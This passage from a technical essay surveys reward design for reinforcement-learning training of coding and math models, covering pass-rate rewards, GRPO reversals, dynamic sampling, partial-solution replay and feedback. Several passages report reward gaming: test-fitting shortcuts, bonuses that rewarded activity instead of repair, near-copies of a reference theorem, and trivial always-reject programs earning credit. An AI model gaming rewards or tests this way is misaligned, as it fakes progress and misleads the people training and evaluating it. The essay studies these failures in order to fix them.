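The earlier matrix-product problem, where the answer for each cell of a grid is the product of all the other cells modulo 12345, shows how pass rates can reward the wrong program. The slow program, which passed 84 percent of the tests, relies on dividing large integers. This works as long as no cell is zero, but the integers grow quickly. The product of 10,000 nine-digit numbers has about 90,000 digits.

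Taking the remainder before dividing would keep the numbers small but give wrong answers. If the cells are 3 and 4115, their product is exactly 12345, so the remainder is 0. Dividing 0 by 3 gives 0, but the answer for the first cell is 4115. An efficient program can avoid division by multiplying the product of all earlier cells by the product of all later ones, taking the remainder after each multiplication. The model would have to replace the slow program's method to correct it, because adjusting a line would not be enough.

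The pass-rate reward made the slow program more likely and the more helpful program, which had a logical error, less likely. This can happen only if the group's average pass rate falls between the two programs' pass rates. If both programs were above the average, the update would reinforce both, but the slow one more strongly.

Such reversals occurred in 116 of the 318 groups that contained both helpful and harmful programs, as labeled by DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues classed a failed program as helpful if it was fixable, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on shortcuts that fit the tests, or was too slow. They also found conflicts within the update itself on 225 of the 392 problems, where at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

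The 225 conflicts are less serious than they may seem, because a conflict requires only one helpful and one harmful program with positive advantages. If a group had four programs of each kind, and each program had an independent 50 percent chance of a positive advantage, a conflict would occur 88 percent of the time. The reversals are more informative. If the pass rate were unrelated to the labels and both kinds were equally common, the best harmful program would score higher than the best helpful one about half the time, ignoring ties. The observed rate of 36.5 percent suggests that the pass rate is a weak guide, but better than chance.

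The labels also depend on the judge. The original instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced the verdict. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other instructions and with GPT-5.4:

| Judge and instructions | Problems with both kinds | Harmful program ahead | Conflicts among 392 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 318 | 36.5% | 225 |
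| DeepSeek-R1, pass rate hidden | 270 | 37.4% | 164 |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter about "harmful" | 211 | 32.2% | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter about "helpful" | 251 | 36.7% | 152 |
| GPT-5.4, original | 212 | 28.8% | 90 |
| GPT-5.4, pass rate hidden | 215 | 34.4% | 104 |
| GPT-5.4, stricter about "harmful" | 200 | 36.0% | 84 |
| GPT-5.4, stricter about "helpful" | 195 | 37.4% | 93 |

The share of reversals stays between 29 and 37 percent, so it doesn't depend much on the judge. The number of conflicts falls from 225 to between 84 and 164, so conflicts affect most problems only with the original judge and instructions.

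Another weakness of all eight versions is that the judge compares each program with a single reference. For example, the reference might find a median by sorting the list, while another program repeatedly removes the smallest and largest numbers until one or two remain. If that program contained one small mistake, the judge might label it harmful for using a different algorithm, even though a small edit would make it correct. Li and colleagues also don't report whether the programs labelled harmful were the ones whose updates lowered the reference's probability.

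When rewards are graded, a failed sample gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below the lowest reward that counts as correct. With pass rates, that threshold would be 1. The slow matrix program would then have an advantage of −0.16 before scaling, so the update would no longer reinforce it. But a more helpful program that passed half the tests would get −0.5, so the two would still be ranked in the wrong order.

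### What one reference and one step can miss

Training aims to raise the success probability p, not the probability of one particular program. An update could raise p by favoring correct programs that are very different from the reference, and still leave Δ close to 0. Suk and Duan's gradient gap avoids this problem because it averages over all correct outputs, weighted by how likely the model is to write them. That average is hard to estimate when the model almost never succeeds, but several references that use different algorithms would be a better substitute for it than one.

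Evidence from mathematics suggests that the choice of reference matters. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a simplified gradient for each correct answer with that of an expert's solution, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. On six problems, correct answers that used the expert's method averaged 0.45, while those that used another method averaged 0.13. Across all correct answers, the average was 0.10 before training. An update towards a typical correct answer might therefore do little to move the model towards a particular reference solution.

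A single step also can't capture progress through intermediate programs. In the median example, some sequences of repairs raise the pass rate several times before the program is correct, and early steps could matter even if they barely change the reference's probability. The probe doesn't measure how an update on one problem affects another, either. Such effects might have contributed to the DeepSeek model's faster early progress under the pass-rate reward, which near-zero shifts on unsolved problems don't explain.

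A larger one-step gain in the log-probability of correct answers doesn't guarantee a better model. Deng and colleagues found that dropping all penalties for wrong answers often increased this gain. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 39.8 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for ordinary GRPO. Removing the penalty only from the tokens that most reduced the probability of correct answers raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training comparisons.

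The early checkpoint is a reasonable choice because partial credit should help most when full passes are rare, but the failures that remain later in training may be of a different kind. The results may also differ outside competitive programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model worked on larger software projects, and 59 percent of its 83 failed runs passed at least 80 percent of the tests for the requested behavior. One run built nearly the whole feature but failed 16 of 137 tests because it defined two functions in the wrong place. When most failures are near misses like this one, a high pass rate may more often mean the program needs only a small repair.

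Editing existing software creates a different problem because a patch can break tests that already pass. *CodeLift* (2026) reports that with a pass-rate reward, 58.3 percent of positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Such a patch can score above its group's average if other patches in the group break tests. Training with this reward collapsed early.

### Rewards based on gradient direction

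A trainer that can measure whether an update points towards a reference can also use that measurement as a reward. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng and colleagues give each correct answer a reward of 1 plus a bonus. The bonus is half the amount by which the answer's similarity to the expert's solution exceeds the average for correct answers in the group, or 0 if the similarity is below average. To save computation, they calculate gradients only through the network's output layer, and this calculation adds about 8 percent to training time.

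Adding the bonus to GRPO raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.0 to 9.2 percent on one mathematics competition and from 4.5 to 6.0 percent on another, averaged over ten training runs. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the method doesn't help when every sample fails. Training only on similarity to an expert's gradient, with no reward for correctness, produced a much worse model than ordinary GRPO did.

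*CompassPlay* (2026) applies the idea to choosing problems instead of scoring programs. One model both invents coding tasks and learns to solve them. A task gets a higher reward if the one-step approximation used in the probe predicts that training on its solution would reduce the model's error on a fixed set of reference problems. Over three runs of each method, average accuracy on three coding benchmarks was 58.4 percent, compared with 56.9 percent when the reward depended only on difficulty. This is some evidence that one-step gradient measurements can predict whether training will help, although the experiment doesn't test whether they can identify a promising failed program.

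Rewarding alignment with a reference can also encourage copying. In a version of the method for mathematical proofs, the model invented each new theorem while shown an existing one, whose proof served as the reference. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the theorems eligible for a reward were close copies of the theorem shown. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

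## Training when almost no program passes

A binary reward produces very few updates for a model that almost never solves its training problems. Developers can run into this when they move from short exercises to repairing real software. Verma describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from public software projects. The model issued commands in a sealed copy of each project, read the output, and had to edit the code so that the project's tests passed. The training set contained about 280 bug reports.

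### A stable run that learned nothing

| Run | Main changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO with a binary reward | Collapsed within about 30 updates |
| 2 | A penalty for drifting and a method for preserving variety | Survived, but unsteadily |
| 3 | Stronger versions of both | Stable variety, falling reward |
| 4 | Different averaging over tokens, and bonuses for intermediate work | First stable reward, but early overfitting |
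| 5 | Constant learning rate | Collapsed after 18 to 22 updates |
| 6 | Lower, decaying learning rate and at most ten turns | Stable for 146 updates, no new repairs |

In the first run, the entropy of the model's token choices fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The few groups with mixed results probably caused most of this change, because groups in which every sample failed produce no update. A handful of lucky samples could therefore have had a very large influence.

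From the fourth run on, the reward included bonuses for the length of the response, the commands run, the output produced and the changes made to the code. With these bonuses, samples that all failed the tests could receive different rewards, so GRPO could compare them. In the sixth run, the average reward was 0.196 after 16 updates and 0.181 at the end. Only about 5 percent of samples passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same problems as before.

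Most of that 0.181 must have come from the bonuses. If passing the tests earned at most 1 point, the 5 percent of samples that passed any could have added at most 0.05 to the average. Because GRPO enlarges small differences in reward, a failed sample could get a large advantage just for running more commands than the others. Verma concludes that the bonuses rewarded activity instead of repair. The other changes kept the model's outputs varied, but they didn't make successful repairs more frequent.

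Verma also blames the small training set, the single reward for up to ten turns, and the model's size. Size alone can't explain the failure. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with binary rewards on different software problems. Even without their new method, the model solved up to 27.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Verma recommends different training tasks and more detailed feedback, and doesn't claim that a 14-billion-parameter model is too small for programming.

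### Discarding groups with equal rewards

One common response is to train only on groups of samples in which some pass and some fail. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. The trainer draws 16 samples for each problem, discards the group if all pass or all fail, and continues with other problems until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update.

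*DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale* trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for school students. Plain GRPO reached 30 percent, four other changes raised this to 42, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50. Dynamic sampling increased the number of samples per update, but training needed fewer updates and took less time.

This gain is little evidence of how the method handles unsolved problems, because Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with problems the model had already mastered, whose number kept growing during training. If every sample for a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem with or without the filter. Dynamic sampling fills the gaps in the batch with other problems, but it provides no information about errors and doesn't directly make success more likely.

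Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose samples all pass or all fail, needs many more samples when success is rare. If every problem has a success probability p of 0.01, the trainer needs about 108 samples to find one group of 16 with mixed results. At p = 0.0001, it needs about 10,000. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for school mathematics, found that dynamic sampling generated up to three to nine times more samples per batch. The model's developers saved leftover groups with mixed results for the next batch.

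*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling also held back accuracy after about 75 updates. It says this happened because the filter can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave only worse ones. But DAPO's rule removes whole groups of responses, so either the experiment used a different filter or the explanation is wrong.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard problems, filtering leaves the average advantage of correct samples almost unchanged but greatly increases the average penalty for incorrect ones. For example, at p = 0.01, a failed program in a group of 16 has only a 14 percent chance of sharing its group with a success, so keeping only these mixed groups makes its average penalty about seven times as large. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes more than to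 repeat its rare successes. However, the advantages in every group sum to zero. Filtering also makes correct samples almost seven times as common in the batch, so the total weight on successes grows as much as the total weight on failures.

A trainer can keep sampling a hard problem instead of giving up after a fixed number of samples. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes this because a fixed group size makes DAPO likely to discard hard problems. But the number of samples needed rises quickly as the pass rate p falls. An even chance of at least one success takes 69 samples at p = 0.01 and about 6,900 at p = 0.0001. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) avoids some of this sampling by stopping once a correct answer appears. If every sample fails, it replaces one with an earlier correct answer to the same problem, which requires the model to have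 solved that problem at least once.

Encouraging more varied samples doesn't reliably produce that first success. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it had failed 128 times in a row. A bonus for randomness made the model's outputs increasingly random but helped it solve few additional problems. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts did worse than ordinary training, because that reward is also 0 when every attempt fails. MaxRL's larger weight for rare successes has the same limitation.

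A model with p = 0.02 would still fail all 128 attempts about 8 percent of the time, so failing them all doesn't mean that p is 0. When Qu and colleagues sampled the hard problems again, the untrained model solved them in 0.6 percent of attempts. Training on only these problems with ordinary GRPO raised that to 13.6 percent, so rare successes were enough to start learning on some of them.

### Adding easier problems

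A model may also learn a skill on problems it sometimes solves and then apply that skill to harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a path-finding task. Each graph has several branches leading from a central point, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path during training on graphs with ten branches of ten points each.

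Four training methods failed on these graphs, including VinePPO and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. VinePPO samples several continuations before and after each step of an answer and credits the step with any change in their success rate. This can locate a useful step only if some continuations succeed. Here none did, so every step received zero credit.

A third method uses a separate model to complete the partial answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried separate models that solved 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs, so about half or more of the steps received nonzero credit. The model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the separate models were too different from it. The fourth method, which rewards at least one success in several attempts, also failed.

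Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five points let the model learn the hard task from the ordinary reward alone. Smaller graphs, with two branches of five points or five branches of two, didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to explore both and then answer, and with two-point branches it learned to look up the answer directly. Training on all four sizes together worked, so the trainer didn't need to know in advance which size would help.

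A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five points solved about 65 percent of the hard graphs. Much of the improvement therefore came from a skill that carried over directly, before the model had received any reward on the hard task. Training on easier problems can make success on hard ones much more frequent, although it doesn't show where a failed answer went wrong.

Qu and colleagues found the opposite effect on mathematics. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved them in 13.6 percent of attempts. Adding 256 easier problems lowered this rate to 8.2 percent, and adding about 1,000 lowered it to 2.2 percent. They attribute the drop to interference, in which updates mostly improve performance on problems that already earn rewards. The slope p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a problem with p = 0.3 and 0.005 for one with p = 0.005. The hard problems made up only a fifth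 of the largest mixture, so some of the drop may come from fewer attempts at each one.

The two results are compatible if easier problems help only when they teach a skill that the hard ones require. In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with one easier one. A closely related easier problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one of similar difficulty slowed it greatly.

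Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar pattern in programming. In the target problems, the model had to recognize whether a coloured tape contained a certain sequence. Training first on other pattern-matching problems led to near-complete success, but performance stayed low after training first on about equally difficult problems that treated the colours as binary numbers. Developers who have only hard problems and tests therefore need to find or build suitable easier problems.

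### Starting partway through a solution

The trainer can give the model the beginning of a solution to the hard problem instead of switching to an easier one. Suppose a correct program requires ten independent choices, and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, and 98 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If the trainer supplies the first seven choices, the success rate rises to one in eight, and only 12 percent of groups contain no success.

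Qu and colleagues used the beginnings of human solutions in this way. For each problem, they tried several lengths and kept the shortest beginning from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a randomly chosen beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these beginnings, but didn't train it to reproduce the human text.

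Without help at test time, the trained model solved the hard problems in 15.5 percent of attempts, compared with 13.6 percent after ordinary training. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 32.9 to 42.5 percent. The method also prevented most of the damage from including easier problems in the training mixture. With about 1,000 of them included, the single-attempt success rate was 14.0 percent with the method and 2.2 percent without it.

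Imitating the full human solutions worked much worse, at 2.0 percent. Qu and colleagues suggest that human solutions differ too much from the model's own way of reasoning. When the model continues a partial human solution, it writes the rest itself and often revisits earlier steps in its own words. To test whether this revisiting mattered, they told the model not to repeat or return to the supplied text. The model then did better on problems where it was given part of a solution and worse on problems where it was not, which supports their explanation.

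Zhu and colleagues use the beginnings of the model's own attempts, so they don't need human solutions. If one or two of eight samples pass, the trainer replays the first part of a successful attempt and the model continues from there. If six or seven pass, the trainer replays the first part of a failed attempt. It adjusts the length of the replayed part to keep the success rate of the continuations near 50 percent. For software repairs, the system reruns the saved commands to restore the files' state.

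On software repairs, Qwen3-14B matched the ordinary run's best score after 170 updates instead of 300, in half the time. Its own best score was 29.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.4 percent for the ordinary run. Qwen3-32B reached about the same level as its ordinary run after 290 updates instead of 410. These results come from one training run per method, though Zhu and colleagues evaluated each saved model eight times.

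Most of the speed-up may have come from making easy problems harder. In a mathematics experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary run took 211 updates to reach its peak training score. Replaying successful beginnings on problems with one or two successes in eight samples reduced this to 186, and also replaying failed ones reduced it to 110. If all eight samples fail, the method has no successful beginning to replay and discards the group, as DAPO does.

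Replaying a beginning mainly makes success more frequent. It also means that all samples in the new group share the replayed text, so differences in their rewards must come from what follows. Comparing the rewards still doesn't identify the individual tokens that mattered.

### Partial credit before the binary reward

Pass-rate rewards had little lasting effect on models that already solved many of their training problems, but they can make a large difference when a model initially solves none. Sun and colleagues tested this with Manufactoria, a puzzle game they turned into a small programming language. A program reads a robot's coloured tape, removes or adds colours, and accepts or rejects the robot. The target problems asked for programs that accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

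Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each, and because the language was new, the model could not have copied solutions from its earlier training. GRPO training on 742 problems made no progress with the binary reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, that share rose at first but levelled off after about 100 updates, and fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passed every test.

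Sun and colleagues warmed up the model with the pass-rate reward, then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 more updates, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. That share then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all the problems. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same long plateau and sudden rise.

Each update used 768 samples. A success rate of 0.01 percent gives about one passing program every 13 updates, while 0.5 percent gives about four per update. The warm-up therefore only had to make the complete solution common enough for the binary reward to reinforce it.

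Sun and colleagues interpret the sudden rise as the discovery of a key strategy. They may be right, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't prove it, because steady learning can produce a similar curve. In the median example with one uncertain token, the success probability also stayed low most of the time and then rose quickly, even though a single token can't involve a new strategy.

The pass-rate reward may have stalled because some useless programs earn partial credit. A program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct, much as the median program that always returns 5 passes the tests whose answer is 5. The binary reward removes the incentive to write such programs.

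Sun's model earned partial credit for passing actual tests, whereas Verma's bonuses rewarded signs of activity. Even so, a warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the pass rate rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

Rewarding the fraction of tests a program passes needs no tests beyond the original suite, but it works only if programs that pass more tests are closer to a full solution often enough for training to produce a first success. The pass rate also doesn't show where in the program a mistake is.

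### Showing the model its errors

Both the binary reward and the pass rate discard the local information in a program's wrong outputs and error messages. An error message, for instance, can identify the line where the program crashed.

Reflexion (2023) adds execution feedback to the prompt for the next attempt, together with the model's own written comments on what went wrong. It doesn't change the model's parameters. *MURPHY* (2025) uses execution feedback during training. The model first writes eight programs for a problem. The trainer then shows it each failed program with the error messages or failing tests, and the model writes eight revisions of each, so one problem can produce up to 72 programs.

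Feedback can produce an update even when all eight first attempts fail. If feedback raises p from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success rises from about 8 percent to 57 percent. MURPHY also passes credit from revisions back to the programs they revise. In its more successful version, a failed program receives the highest reward earned by any of its revisions. If only one of eight failed programs leads to a correct revision, that program gets an advantage of about 2.65 in the first group, the same as if it alone had passed.

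That makes the failed program more likely, which is useful if the model will get another attempt but not if its first answer is final. MURPHY's results fit this concern. OLMo-2-7B, trained with MURPHY on 1,000 programming problems, solved 52.2 percent of HumanEval within three attempts, 6.2 points more than with the best competing method. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-4B scored 4.2 points higher within five attempts than with the best alternative. With one attempt, MURPHY was roughly level with the other methods, and in one comparison it was 1.3 points worse.

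These experiments don't show whether feedback can help a model start learning when almost no program passes. After training, the OLMo model solved 45.5 percent of HumanEval on its first attempt, so those problems were not nearly impossible for it. MURPHY's usual reward was also the proportion of tests passed, so its results reflect both partial credit and textual feedback.

Sun and colleagues added feedback to their much harder Manufactoria training after the warm-up, and also reused up to three earlier correct answers to the same problem. Reusing answers made the sudden rise come earlier, and adding one round of feedback made it come earlier still, but training became less stable. An error message can help only if the model can connect it to the part of the program that needs to change, and the model often repeated its original wrong solution even after seeing which tests had failed.

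The feedback also reaches the model as text in its prompt. GRPO still assigns one advantage to each whole revision, so the error message doesn't directly provide a gradient for the faulty token. To use the feedback, the trainer needs readable error messages or test details, and a model that can act on them.

### Learning from a stronger model

In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher model grades every token that the student model writes, so each token gets its own signal. In the median example, a teacher could favour the correct token at the faulty index even if the student's program fails every test.

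Verma recommends this method after the unsuccessful SWE-bench runs, but hasn't shown that it solves the same repair tasks. In a trial on school mathematics, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. The student was already almost as good as the teacher on those problems, so the trial showed only that the training system worked.

The teacher and student models must divide text into the same tokens, because the method compares their probabilities one token at a time. They must also see the conversation in the same format, and training has to exclude tool output, such as test logs. The training problems should be ones the teacher can solve and the student can't. If the teacher fails too, its probabilities may favour the same mistakes.
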